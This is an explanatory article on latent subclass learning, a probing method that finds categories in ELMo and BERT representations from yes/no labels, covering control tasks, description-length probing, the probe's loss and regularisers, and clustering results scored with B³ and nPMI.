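# Latent Subclass Learning: finding the categories in a language model's representations without giving a probe the labels

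## What a probe shows, and why one might withhold the labels

Latent subclass learning (LSL) is a method for finding the categories in a language model's internal representations. *Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) introduced it as a modification of probing, the standard technique of training a small classifier on a model's internal vectors to find out what they contain. An ordinary probe learns from examples that human annotators have already sorted into categories, whereas an LSL probe learns only from a yes/no label, such as whether a phrase is a named entity, and has to divide the "yes" cases into unnamed subclasses. The researcher then compares those subclasses with the categories linguists use. LSL withholds the finer labels because of a dispute over what a successful probe proves.

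### Encoders, representations and probes

An encoder is a pretrained model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as the word's representation. Older word vectors were the same wherever a word occurred. An encoder computes them afresh for each sentence, so "Vinken" in a newspaper sentence about a man named Pierre Vinken gets a different vector than it would as the name of a firm.

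The published LSL results are about ELMo and BERT, two encoders from 2018. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which combines two language models, one running left to right and one right to left, so that every word's vector depends on the whole sentence. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a model that uses the words to the left and right together in every layer. Both are now far behind current language models.

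A probe takes such vectors as its input. The researcher freezes the encoder, so that training changes only the probe, and supplies examples with gold labels, which are categories assigned by human annotators. A common label set for named entities has 18 categories, including PERSON, DATE and ORG (organisation), and "Pierre Vinken" is a PERSON. The probe learns to predict the label from the vectors, and the researcher tests it on phrases that were not in the training data. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) introduced edge probing, in which the probe receives only the vectors inside the phrase. Any information it uses from the rest of the sentence, such as whether the verb usually takes a human subject, must already be in the vectors for "Pierre" and "Vinken".

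A high score from the probe may not mean that the encoder has learned what a person is. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained a named-entity probe on the first layer of ELMo, and it reached 95.0% accuracy. They then replaced all of ELMo's trained weights above the embedding layer, which handles words without context, with random ones. A probe on the resulting model still reached 93.5%.

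### Memorisation and capacity

A probe may get scores like these by memorising which label goes with each word. The word "Vinken" is fairly easy to identify from its vector, so a probe trained on the name with the label PERSON can store that pair and label the name correctly when it appears again, whether or not the encoder groups people together.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew one of these tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and attached it to every occurrence of that word. The random tags correspond to nothing in the language, so a probe should be able to predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on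 the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing. Selectivity can also complicate a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input.

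Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the answer to the worry about high probe accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for part-of-speech tagging in those languages. Researchers also adapt controls to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on the step-by-step reasoning of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The likely shortcut was a hidden state's position in the reasoning, so one of the controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

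Selectivity can conflict with other ways of judging a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that prompts the model itself instead of using a separate classifier. This probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. It therefore had the lowest selectivity in the comparison, which would make it the worst probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The contradiction casts doubt on the assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

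Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of handicapping the probe. Remembering words is part of knowing a language, they argue, so why prefer a classifier that is bad at it? They recommend the strongest probe one can train, and they have a mathematical argument for it. Write T for the label and R for the representation. The information that the representation carries about the label is the mutual information

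I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one looks at the vector and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly. A probe's expected loss (its cross-entropy) gives an upper bound on it, and the bound gets tighter as the probe's predictions approach the true probabilities. A weak probe therefore understates the information. On this view the best-performing probe is always the right one, however complex it is.

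The argument is sound as far as it goes, but its consequences are awkward for anyone who wants to learn about encoders. If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, one could in principle recover a sentence from its vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. This may be why ELMo does so well with random weights, which can scramble the information without removing it. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about BERT. They concede that how easily a probe can extract the information is still worth measuring, but they leave the definition of "easily" to others.

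Voita and Titov had proposed something close to one a few weeks earlier. Suppose that two people, Alice and Bob, both hold the vectors, but only Alice holds the labels. How many bits must she send so that Bob can reconstruct them? A probe shortens the message, because a label that it predicts with confidence costs almost nothing to send. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the cost of conveying it counts as well. The minimum total is the description length of the labels, and there are two practical ways to estimate it:

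- The variational code adds the cost of the probe's weights directly to the cost of the labels.
- The online code sends the labels in growing blocks and retrains the probe after each one. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well makes the early blocks expensive.

The two codes broadly agreed, and they showed that real parts of speech were easier to extract than random control tags, where accuracy suggested the opposite. On ELMo's embedding layer, the probe scored 96.3% on the control tags and 93.7% on the real ones, but the variational code needed 267 kilobits for the control tags and 163 for the real ones. For named entities, the variational code needed 27 kilobits with ELMo's trained first layer and 34 with the randomised version, a much clearer difference than the accuracies of 95.0% and 93.5%.

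Pimentel and colleagues measure the amount of information, while Voita and Titov measure the effort needed to extract it. Effort seems more useful for studying encoders, because the sentence fixes the amount of information. Both approaches require a set of gold labels.

### Categories that somebody chose in advance

A supervised probe can test whether the label PERSON is easy to predict from an encoder's vectors. It cannot reveal that the encoder groups people with companies, or separates public figures from everyone else, unless an annotator marked that distinction. Belinkov (2021) treats this limit as inherent to probing in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. Researchers can study only the properties that existing datasets annotate, often only in English, and they tend to look for properties they already believe are relevant.

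The choice of labels can also change what a probe finds. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, showed this for semantic roles, the labels that record who did what to whom. Linguists have several competing schemes for these roles. The buyer in a sentence about a purchase would be "Arg0" in PropBank, "Agent" in VerbNet and "Buyer" in FrameNet. The schemes differ greatly in how finely they divide the roles, and in the English data the probe had 5 PropBank labels, 23 VerbNet labels and 189 FrameNet labels. The same English text is annotated under all three schemes, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych could change the labels and hold everything else constant. They trained a linear probe on a multilingual version of BERT, and the probe learned how much weight to give each layer.

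The three probes had similar accuracy, at 96% for PropBank, 94% for VerbNet and 92% for FrameNet, but the layers they relied on differed more. For the verb, the PropBank probe used the same layers as a probe for syntax, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes used layers that carry information about the individual word. Someone using only PropBank would have concluded that BERT handles this part of the task as syntax.

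Probing results can differ even between label sets with the same scheme name. In German, the PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to the German PropBank labels, which earlier researchers had converted from a corpus with FrameNet annotation. The study covers one task and one style of probe, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is elsewhere, but it does show that a probing result depends on both the encoder and the annotation scheme.

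### Between probing and clustering

An obvious alternative is to use no labels at all. Michael and colleagues divide the methods for analysing encoders into two families. Predictive methods, such as probes, measure how well the vectors predict a given property. Descriptive methods analyse the vectors directly, for instance by clustering them or plotting them in two dimensions. Because descriptive methods do not depend on predefined categories, they can reveal patterns that no one thought to look for.

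Clustering algorithms don't let a researcher control which distinctions they find. They group vectors by whatever differences are largest, and in earlier studies of BERT these tended to be differences between words or between senses of a word. A researcher who wants to know whether "Pierre Vinken" is grouped with other people may instead get a cluster of phrases that share a word. The representations could still distinguish people from dates, even if larger differences determined the clusters.

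LSL borrows from each family. The researcher picks a yes/no task, such as whether a noun phrase is a named entity, to steer the probe towards the part of the representation that bears on entities. "Pierre Vinken", a date and a company name are all labelled "yes", and nothing in the training data distinguishes them. The probe can classify a phrase as a "yes" only through one of several unnamed subclasses. In Michael and colleagues' introductory example, "Pierre Vinken" is assigned to subclass 2. The researcher consults the gold labels only after this step, and finds that subclass 2 matches PERSON well.

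This weakens the earlier objections but does not remove them all. An LSL probe can still memorise that "Vinken" is part of an entity, but that would not lead it to group Vinken with other people. The probe's capacity still matters, so Michael and colleagues follow Hewitt and Liang's advice and keep the hidden layer small. Researchers must also still choose the yes/no task in advance and find data for it, and they need gold labels to measure how well the subclasses match known categories.

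Michael and colleagues claim "high specificity" for the test, which in statistics means that it rarely comes out positive when there is nothing to find. The probe is trained to tell entities from other noun phrases. Other terms in the training objective encourage it to use many subclasses and assign inputs to them with confidence, but none of these terms refers to a gold category. If a subclass full of people still appears, the distinction between people and other entities is very probably prominent in the vectors.

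That is a good argument, but the paper reports no rate of false alarms to support it. The argument also leaves some doubt about what the members of a subclass have in common. People's names have a typical form, so a cluster of people could reflect either that form or the concept of a person. Michael and colleagues allow for this, since they claim that the familiar concepts "or similar ones" are present. The presence of these concepts does not show that the encoder uses them.

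They also admit that the test has "low power", meaning it can easily miss structure that exists. If no subclass corresponds to laws, for example, the encoder may still represent them, and a supervised probe might find them easily. The subclasses may also change with the design of the probe, the data, or how the encoder splits words into pieces. The absence of a category therefore proves very little, although finding a recognisable one is strong evidence that the encoder represents it.

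When Belinkov reviewed the field a year later, LSL was the only available solution to the problem of choosing categories in advance. Belinkov called it "an isolated effort" and concluded that probes were still mainly useful to people who already had some idea of what they would find.

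## Building and training the probe

An LSL probe is an edge probe with a different output layer and two extra terms in its training loss. The data also need preparation, because the probe is trained on a yes/no question and most linguistic datasets have finer labels.

### Turning labels into a yes/no question

Michael and colleagues count every phrase or pair of words with a gold label as a positive example and add about as many negative ones. They draw the negatives differently for each of their four main tasks.

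| Task | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Noun phrases that name an entity | Random noun phrases that are not entities |
| Nonterminals | Constituents, the phrases in a sentence's syntax tree | Random stretches of words that are not constituents |
| Syntactic dependencies | Two words with a direct grammatical link, such as a verb and its subject | Random pairs of words with no such link |
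| Semantic roles | A predicate (usually a verb) and one of its arguments | The closest predicate–argument pairs that do not belong together |

The dependencies come from the English Web Treebank and the other three tasks from OntoNotes 5.0, a large annotated corpus.

The choice of negatives matters because the probe needs only the features that separate them from the positives. If the negatives for named entities were random strings of words, a probe could do well by checking whether a string was a phrase at all, using little information about people or dates. Drawing the negatives from noun phrases prevents this. The nearby pairs in the semantic role task probably serve a similar purpose, since arguments tend to be close to their verbs and distance alone would identify many random pairs as negatives. The dependency task seems more vulnerable to this problem because it uses random pairs.

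### From the encoder to a feature vector

The next steps come from edge probing. For each word, the probe computes a weighted sum of the vectors from all the encoder's layers and learns the weights during training. *What do you learn from context?* compared this with joining the top layer to the word embeddings. The weighted sum scored 1 to 3 points higher on average for BERT and a similar model, GPT, probably because the most useful information is in the middle layers.

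Phrases vary in length, but the probe needs a single vector of fixed size. It therefore uses self-attentive pooling, which gives each word in the phrase a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the word vectors. For tasks about pairs of phrases, the probe pools each phrase separately and joins the two vectors end to end. Because BERT splits rare words into pieces, whoever builds the probe also has to convert the annotators' word positions into BERT's token positions.

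Finally, a small hidden layer turns the pooled vector into a feature vector x. The encoder is frozen, but the layer weights, the pooling and the hidden layer all change during training. LSL therefore clusters the features in x, which the probe has learned to extract, not the encoder's raw vectors, so the yes/no task influences which clusters it finds. A very flexible hidden layer could also create divisions that were barely present in the encoder's vectors.

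### The output layer

An ordinary yes/no classifier multiplies x by one vector of weights and passes the resulting score through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. LSL uses N vectors of weights, W₁ to W_N, one for each latent subclass. They produce N scores, the latent logits, and the probability of "yes" is

P(yes | x) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(Wᵢx)).

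If S is the sum, then σ(log S) simplifies to S/(1 + S). This is the formula for a standard classifier with N + 1 classes, in which the extra class, called the null class, means "no". Its score is always 0, so it contributes exp(0) = 1 to the denominator. The training loss compares only the total probability of the other N classes with the yes/no label, so it doesn't depend on how that total is divided among them.

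The probe can therefore output "no" only if all N scores are well below zero. With 32 subclasses and every score at 0, the probability of "yes" is 32/33, or 97%.

To find an input's subclass, Michael and colleagues leave out the null class and divide each exp(Wᵢx) by S. The resulting probabilities add up to 1, and the input belongs to the subclass with the highest one. They write C(x) for these probabilities and Ĉ(x) for the most probable subclass.

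The yes/no loss alone tends to leave most subclasses empty. On a positive input, training raises each latent logit in proportion to its subclass's current probability. A subclass with 84% of the probability gets 84% of the total increase, so small early advantages grow.

### Two regularisers

Michael and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss. Both use entropy, H, which is 0 when one subclass has all the probability and log N, its maximum, when all N subclasses are equally likely.

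The batch-level term encourages the probe to use many subclasses. It averages the subclass probabilities over a batch of training examples and measures how far the entropy of that average falls short of the maximum:

L_be = log N − H(E[C(x)]).

The instance-level term encourages a clear decision on each input. It computes the entropy for each input first and then takes the average:

L_ie = E[H(C(x))].

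The full loss is L_LSL + αL_be + βL_ie, where L_LSL is the yes/no loss and α and β are weights that the researcher sets. If the weights are equal, the two extra terms add up to

α(log N − {H(E[C(x)]) − E[H(C(x))]}).

The expression in curly brackets is the mutual information between the input and its subclass, or how much one learns about the subclass by seeing the input. Since log N is constant, minimising the two terms maximises this information. High mutual information does not guarantee a meaningful division, because a probe that sorted phrases into equal groups by length would also achieve it. Any link to linguistic categories has to come from the features that the probe extracts for its yes/no task.

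Suppose, for example, that N = 3 and a phrase has latent logits (2, 0, −1). Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 8.76, so the probability of "yes" is 8.76/9.76 = 0.90. The subclass probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, with an entropy of 0.52 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum for three subclasses is log 3, or 1.10.

A second phrase with logits (−1, 2, 0) has the same probability of "yes" and the same entropy as the first, but its most likely subclass is 2. The average subclass probabilities for the pair are 0.44, 0.48 and 0.08, with an entropy of 0.91. The batch-level loss is 1.10 − 0.91 = 0.19, the instance-level loss is 0.52, and the mutual information is 0.91 − 0.52 = 0.39.

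If the probe were completely certain about both phrases, the instance-level loss would fall to 0 and the mutual information would rise to log 2, or 0.69. But the batch-level loss would also rise, from 0.19 to 0.41, because two confident assignments can fill only two of the three subclasses. With small batches, the batch-level term penalises confidence for no good reason, so a probe with 32 subclasses needs batches with many more than 32 positives.

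### Diversity and uncertainty

Two metrics describe the finished clustering without reference to gold labels. Diversity is the effective number of subclasses in use:

diversity = exp(H(E[Ĉ(x)])).

Diversity counts only the winning subclass for each input. In the example, one phrase goes to subclass 1 and the other to subclass 2, so the diversity is exp(log 2) = 2. If 99 of 100 phrases went to one subclass and the last to another, the diversity would be barely above 1. The 18 gold labels for named entities have a diversity of only 9.71 because some are much more common than others.

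Uncertainty is the average number of subclasses between which the probe hesitates:

uncertainty = E[exp(H(C(x)))].

Both phrases in the example have an entropy of 0.52, which gives an uncertainty of 1.69. A probe that was always certain would score 1.

Michael and colleagues compute both metrics only on gold positives, including entities that the probe wrongly rejects. This is possible because every input has a highest-scoring subclass, even when the null class scores higher.

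Michael and colleagues say they take the regularisers' averages "over a batch", but not whether the negatives in the batch count. The paper's ACL Anthology page lists a PDF and a video but no code that would settle the question. The difference could be substantial, because negatives also have subclass probabilities and make up about half of each batch. If they count, the probe can partly satisfy the batch-level term by spreading ordinary noun phrases over many subclasses while keeping the entities together in a few. Taken literally, the formulas include all inputs, but restricting them to positives would match the metrics. Anyone who rebuilds the probe should try both versions and report which one they used.

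### The settings and their reasons

All the published LSL probes have N = 32 latent subclasses. This is a maximum, and the probe can leave subclasses empty. In preliminary experiments, Michael and colleagues found similar results and diversity with larger values of N, so the exact number doesn't seem to matter much as long as it is high enough.

They set both regulariser weights to 1.5, based on agreement with the gold labels in preliminary runs with BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT, on named entities and syntactic dependencies. So the gold labels had some influence on the probe before the final comparison. The influence is weak because choosing the weights doesn't give the probe information about which phrases are people, but the choice can still favour clusterings about as fine as the annotators' own. A researcher without gold labels could not repeat this step and would have to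 keep the published weights or choose new ones by diversity and uncertainty.

The regularisers also conflict mildly with the gold labels. The batch-level term is lowest when all 32 subclasses are equally common, but entity types are not equally common. A probe that reproduced the gold categories perfectly would still have a batch-level loss of log 32 − log 9.71, or about 1.19, over the entities as a whole. The loss therefore rewards splitting large categories into several subclasses, and such a split need not mean that the encoder's representations are sharply separated there.

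To choose the size of the hidden layer, Michael and colleagues trained ordinary yes/no probes of various sizes on each task and took the smallest size that reached at least 97% of the best probe's performance. This follows Hewitt and Liang, who had found that very small hidden layers limit memorisation with little loss of accuracy. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, their part-of-speech probe was almost as accurate on the real tags, but its accuracy on the random control tags fell by about 12 points, to 80.6%. Switching off random units during training (dropout), the usual remedy, did not help this probe. However, a layer just large enough to answer the yes/no question may discard some of the finer distinctions that LSL is meant to find.

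Two runs that start from different random weights may divide the same phrases differently. Michael and colleagues therefore train five probes for each combination of task and encoder and compare every pair with B³, a score for how well two clusterings agree. They keep the probe that agrees best with the other four on average, which selects a typical run without using gold labels. They describe the variance between runs as low but don't give the pairwise scores, which would be the most direct evidence of stability.

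### What each regulariser contributes

The preliminary runs also tested the probe with one or both regularisers removed. The table shows the results for BERT-large.

| Training loss | Entities: diversity | Entities: uncertainty | Entities: yes/no accuracy | Dependencies: diversity | Dependencies: uncertainty | Dependencies: yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisers | 2.85 | 1.45 | .96 | 3.50 | 2.07 | .94 |
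| Batch-level only | 4.78 | 31.23 | .96 | 29.83 | 12.33 | .94 |
| Instance-level only | 1.00 | 1.00 | .93 | 2.00 | 1.01 | .94 |
| Both | 7.00 | 1.10 | .88 | 14.96 | 1.35 | .86 |
| Gold labels | 9.71 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 22.91 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Without regularisers, the entity probe puts nearly everything into about three subclasses. The batch-level term alone raises diversity somewhat, but an uncertainty of 31.23 out of a possible 32 means the probe gives every subclass almost the same probability for every entity. This satisfies the term, because the average of many even distributions is also even, but tiny differences then decide which subclass each entity is assigned to. With only the instance-level term, the probe can satisfy it more simply by putting every entity into the same subclass with full confidence.

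Together, the terms rule out both solutions. Diversity is higher with both terms than with the batch-level term alone, because the probe can no longer spread its probabilities by being uncertain about each input and has to assign different entities to different subclasses. On dependencies, the batch-level term alone produced many subclasses, but the probe still spread its probability over about 12 of them on a typical input. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of each term, because Michael and colleagues chose the best weights separately for each version.

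This lowers accuracy on the yes/no task from .96 to .88 for entities, which triples the number of errors. The loss seems acceptable if the aim is to study the clusters, but very low accuracy is a reason for caution. In the main experiments, which use the same weights, the BERT-large probe for nonterminals got only 61% of its yes/no answers right, when guessing would get about 50%. It is hard to argue that a probe has found the relevant part of the representation if it can barely do the task that was meant to help it find that part.

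### A test with a known answer

None of this shows that such a classifier can recover categories that really exist. The true categories inside a language encoder are unknown, but a test with images comes closer to showing it. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) developed a similar classifier in *Subclass Distillation* at about the same time as LSL. They wanted it for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". With only two classes, the teacher's output gives the student little to imitate, so they made the teacher divide each class into subclasses of its own.

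Their classifier splits both classes, whereas LSL splits only the "yes" side. Their auxiliary loss is also different. For each image, they rescale the subclass scores to zero mean and unit variance, then penalise the network when different images in a batch have similar sets of scores. This pushes the images' scores apart, which indirectly spreads the images over the subclasses.

The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Müller and colleagues put aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer into one group and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks into the other. They trained a network to tell the two groups apart, with five subclasses for each, and then matched the subclasses to the original classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. Chance accuracy was 20%, the result of picking at random among the five classes in the correct group.

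Without the auxiliary loss, the subclasses matched the original classes for 39.3% of images, averaged over three runs. With it, they matched for 64.6%, and accuracy on the two groups stayed at 94.2%. The same network trained on all ten labels reached 93.5%. The two-way label and the auxiliary loss were therefore enough to recover most of the hidden class structure, but about a third of the images were still assigned to the wrong subclass. Most of the confusion was among cats, birds and deer.

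The results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 5 points and a best result of 70.2%. The auxiliary loss raised the entropy of subclass use from 1.87 to 3.19 bits, or from about 3.7 to 9.1 effective subclasses out of ten. Measuring this diversity would not have revealed the errors, because a clustering can have nearly the right number of well-filled subclasses and still misplace a third of its members.

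LSL may face a harder problem than Müller and colleagues did. They trained the whole network, so it could develop features that separated the subclasses, while an LSL probe has to work with a frozen encoder. They also gave the network exactly the right number of subclasses. When they instead classified photographs of celebrities as male or female, with ten subclasses for each, some subclasses matched other attributes such as blond hair, but there was no single correct set of subclasses to compare them with.

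The way the classes were grouped may also have helped. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained image networks on broad categories, then used ordinary clustering, rather than a subclass layer, to look for narrower categories in the internal representations. The narrower categories were much easier to recover when each broad category was a random mixture of unrelated things than when it was a natural group. A network can recognise a natural group by what its members share, but it may have to learn each member of a random mixture separately. The CIFAR-10 split, which groups aeroplanes with cats, is closer to a random mixture. Named entities probably fall in between, since dates and people have little in common apart from being named entities.

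The clusters also depended on the network's architecture and training loss. Vision Transformers, which use the same basic architecture as BERT, gave worse clusters than ResNets, an older type of image network, even when the two classified images about equally well. Training with squared error instead of the standard loss made the clusters worse in the last few layers. The layer with the best clusters was not always the one where a supervised probe was most accurate. These results are about images, but they suggest that a difference between the clusters of ELMo and BERT could come from details of architecture or training.

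Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same network from several random starting points, and the clusters matched the true categories about equally well each time. Yet the runs often differed in which images they grouped together. Similar scores against gold labels therefore don't prove that a clustering is stable, which is a good reason to compare runs directly with one another, as LSL does when it selects among five probes. LSL's runs should differ less, because all five probes share the same frozen encoder.

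## Reading the clusters: what ELMo and BERT showed

Michael and colleagues use two scores to compare the probe's subclasses with known categories. B³ measures how closely the subclasses match the gold labels, and nPMI shows which gold labels tend to share a subclass. The results cover only encoders from 2018 and 2019: ELMo, two sizes of BERT, a multilingual BERT (mBERT) and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT.

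### Scoring with B³

In *Entity-Based Cross-Document Coreferencing Using the Vector Space Model*, Bagga and Baldwin devised B³ to score a program that sorted 197 newspaper articles mentioning 35 different John Smiths. For each article, precision is the share of its cluster that is about the same John Smith, and recall is the share of all articles about him that are in the cluster. The final scores are averages over the articles.

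LSL applies the same score to phrases. Suppose three people and one date fall into the clusters {PERSON, PERSON, DATE} and {PERSON}. The two people in the first cluster each have a precision of 2/3, the date has 1/3, and the person in the second cluster has 1, so the average is 0.67. The two people in the first cluster also have a recall of 2/3 each, because their cluster holds two of the three people. The third person has a recall of 1/3 and the date has 1, so the average is again 0.67. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is therefore also 0.67. The scores can also be averaged over a single label, which for PERSON gives a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.56.

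Two reference points help to interpret F1. Putting every phrase into one cluster gives perfect recall but poor precision, and scores .23 on named entities and .11 on dependencies. A BERT-large probe trained on the gold labels scores .87 and .84.

B³ was the only score to meet all four conditions for a good clustering score in the comparison by Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2009), *A comparison of Extrinsic Clustering Evaluation Metrics based on Formal Constraints*. One condition is that a stray item should lower the score less in a cluster that is already mixed than in a clean one. Eight volunteers compared pairs of clusterings, and at least 90% of their judgements supported each condition. But Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, proved that B³ fails another condition they consider essential, that random clusterings should get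 the same score on average, whatever the sizes of their clusters.

If an LSL probe assigned entities to subclasses at random, precision would stay at about .13 however many subclasses it used, while recall would fall as the number grew. A single cluster containing every entity has an F1 of .23, but eight equal random clusters would have an F1 of only about .13. F1 therefore favours coarse clusterings, and comparisons between probes are safest when the probes use a similar number of subclasses. Gösgens and colleagues recommend scores without this bias, such as adjusted mutual information, and a researcher could report one of them alongside B³.

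### What nPMI adds

B³ cannot show which labels the probe confuses. For that, Michael and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information. For two gold labels x and y,

nPMI(x, y) = log[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log P(x, y),

where P(x, y) is the probability of finding the two labels together in a subclass. The result is −1 if they never share a subclass, 0 if they meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur only together. Michael and colleagues do not spell out how they count pairs, but one method that gives the right extremes is to draw a phrase at random and then draw a second from the same subclass, allowing the same phrase twice. In the example above, the chance of drawing a person and then a date is 1/6, slightly below the 3/16 expected from the label frequencies. The nPMI is −0.07, so the clusters barely separate people from dates.

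A perfect clustering would give an nPMI of 1 for each label paired with itself and −1 for every other pair. A clustering that split the people into three pure subclasses would give the same values, because nPMI is insensitive to such splits. B³ recall falls when a label is split, so the two scores complement each other.

The table gives the selected probe's B³ F1 on each task, with its diversity (the effective number of subclasses in use) in brackets. The lexical baseline is the same probe on BERT-large's word-piece embeddings, which contain no context.

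| Task | Gold diversity | Lexical baseline | ELMo | BERT-base | BERT-large | mBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 9.71 | .26 (4.33) | .50 (5.07) | .49 (6.09) | .50 (7.50) | .37 (3.29) | .44 (6.00) |
| Dependencies | 22.91 | .11 (1.33) | .29 (11.11) | .19 (9.69) | .19 (11.22) | .35 (9.40) | .29 (9.84) |
| Dependencies, ignoring direction | 22.91 | .16 (3.39) | .21 (19.12) | .25 (22.79) | .23 (18.51) | .21 (20.31) | .28 (20.53) |
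| Phrase types (nonterminals) | 7.15 | .34 (1.47) | .30 (10.16) | .38 (5.76) | .35 (7.80) | .35 (7.38) | .32 (9.07) |
| Semantic roles | 8.73 | .26 (2.81) | .24 (22.35) | .25 (21.95) | .24 (18.70) | .28 (19.05) | .28 (19.90) |
| Coreference | 1.00 | .87 (1.60) | .16 (14.22) | .16 (14.67) | .17 (15.57) | .16 (13.86) | .16 (13.56) |
| TAC relations | 24.78 | .13 (1.11) | .20 (2.38) | .20 (1.94) | .25 (3.87) | .26 (2.21) | not reported |

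Small differences between encoders probably mean little, since BERT-large scored .48 on entities and .22 on dependencies in the preliminary runs, compared with .50 and .19 here.

### Named entities

The clearest results are for named entities. ELMo and BERT-large both score .50, about twice the lexical baseline's score and a little over half the supervised probe's, but their clusters are very different. For people, F1 is .81 with ELMo and .48 with BERT-large, whose probe tends to group people with places and nationalities. BERT-large does better on dates (.70 against .38), percentages (.60 against .28) and organisations (.54 against .35).

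ELMo's score for PERSON is probably the best evidence in the paper, because the probe grouped people into a few subclasses that contained little else. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may have done worse because it splits rare words into pieces, and many names are rare. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the encoders differ in other ways, including their training data. ELMo was trained on news text, and BERT on Wikipedia and books.

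With both encoders, the probes also grouped ordinals ("third") with small cardinal numbers ("three"), up to about seven, and kept larger cardinals apart. The gold labels instead separate cardinals from ordinals. Michael and colleagues take the probes' grouping as a sign that the encoders represent the size of numbers. Spelling may also contribute, because news writers usually spell out small numbers and ordinals but write large numbers in digits.

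Events, laws and languages score .03 or less with both encoders. Michael and colleagues suggest that these categories require specialised knowledge of the world. They are also rare, and rare labels tend to score low on B³. If one phrase in 200 named a law and all the laws fell into a subclass that held a tenth of the data, their recall would be perfect, but their precision would be .05 and their F1 about .10. The low scores show that these categories did not get subclasses of their own, but the probe may still have kept each category together within a larger subclass.

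The lexical baseline's nPMI scores are close to zero on every task, but the words alone carry some information about entity type. The baseline's precision on entities is .19, whereas random clusters would get about .13. Michael and colleagues therefore overstate the result slightly for entities when they read the scores as virtually no information about the gold categories. The contextual encoders add much more information about entity type, with a precision of .40 for ELMo and .47 for BERT-large.

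### Dependencies

On dependencies, ELMo scores .29 and BERT-large .19, far below the supervised probe's .84. The probes recover broad groups of labels rather than individual ones. With BERT-large, nPMI reveals four:

- links between a verb and its subject, object or other arguments
- links from a noun to words before it, such as articles, adjectives and prepositions
- links from a noun to material after it, such as relative clauses
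- punctuation

The two noun groups differ in word order, so the probe could have formed them without using grammatical function. Word order explains the verb group less easily, because English subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it.

The encoders' ranking on this task also depends on how Michael and colleagues set it up. In another version, the probe ignores which of the two linked words depends on the other. ELMo's diversity then rises from 11 to 19, but its F1 falls to .21, while BERT-large's F1 rises to .23. A claim that ELMo represents dependencies better than BERT would therefore rest on a detail of the task.

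Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, found dependency types by another route. They trained a structural probe, a linear map B that makes the squared distance between two word vectors match the number of links between the words in the syntax tree. The probe learned from the shape of the trees and never received the names of the links. For each linked pair, Chi and colleagues then computed

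B(h_head − h_dependent),

the difference between the two words' vectors after the map, and plotted the differences in two dimensions. Links with the same gold label mostly formed clusters, and English and French examples of a label fell into the same ones. When Chi and colleagues replaced mBERT's trained attention layers with random ones, the clusters mostly gathered examples of a single word, such as "for" or its French equivalent "pour", with hardly any overlap between languages.

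Some of mBERT's clusters differed from the official labels. Negations such as "not" formed their own group, apart from other adverbs, and an earlier version of the annotation scheme had also given negation a separate label. Articles split into definite and indefinite. Other divisions depended on position. Adjectives before the noun were separate from adjectives after it, and phrases that add information such as time or place were grouped with subjects when they came early in the sentence and with objects otherwise.

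Chi and colleagues' evidence is visual. They did not measure agreement with the gold labels, and they warn that plots of this kind can mislead. LSL does measure it for mBERT on English, with mixed results. mBERT's F1 of .35 is the highest of any encoder on the directed task, but when direction is ignored, its F1 falls to .21, tied with ELMo for the lowest among the contextual encoders.

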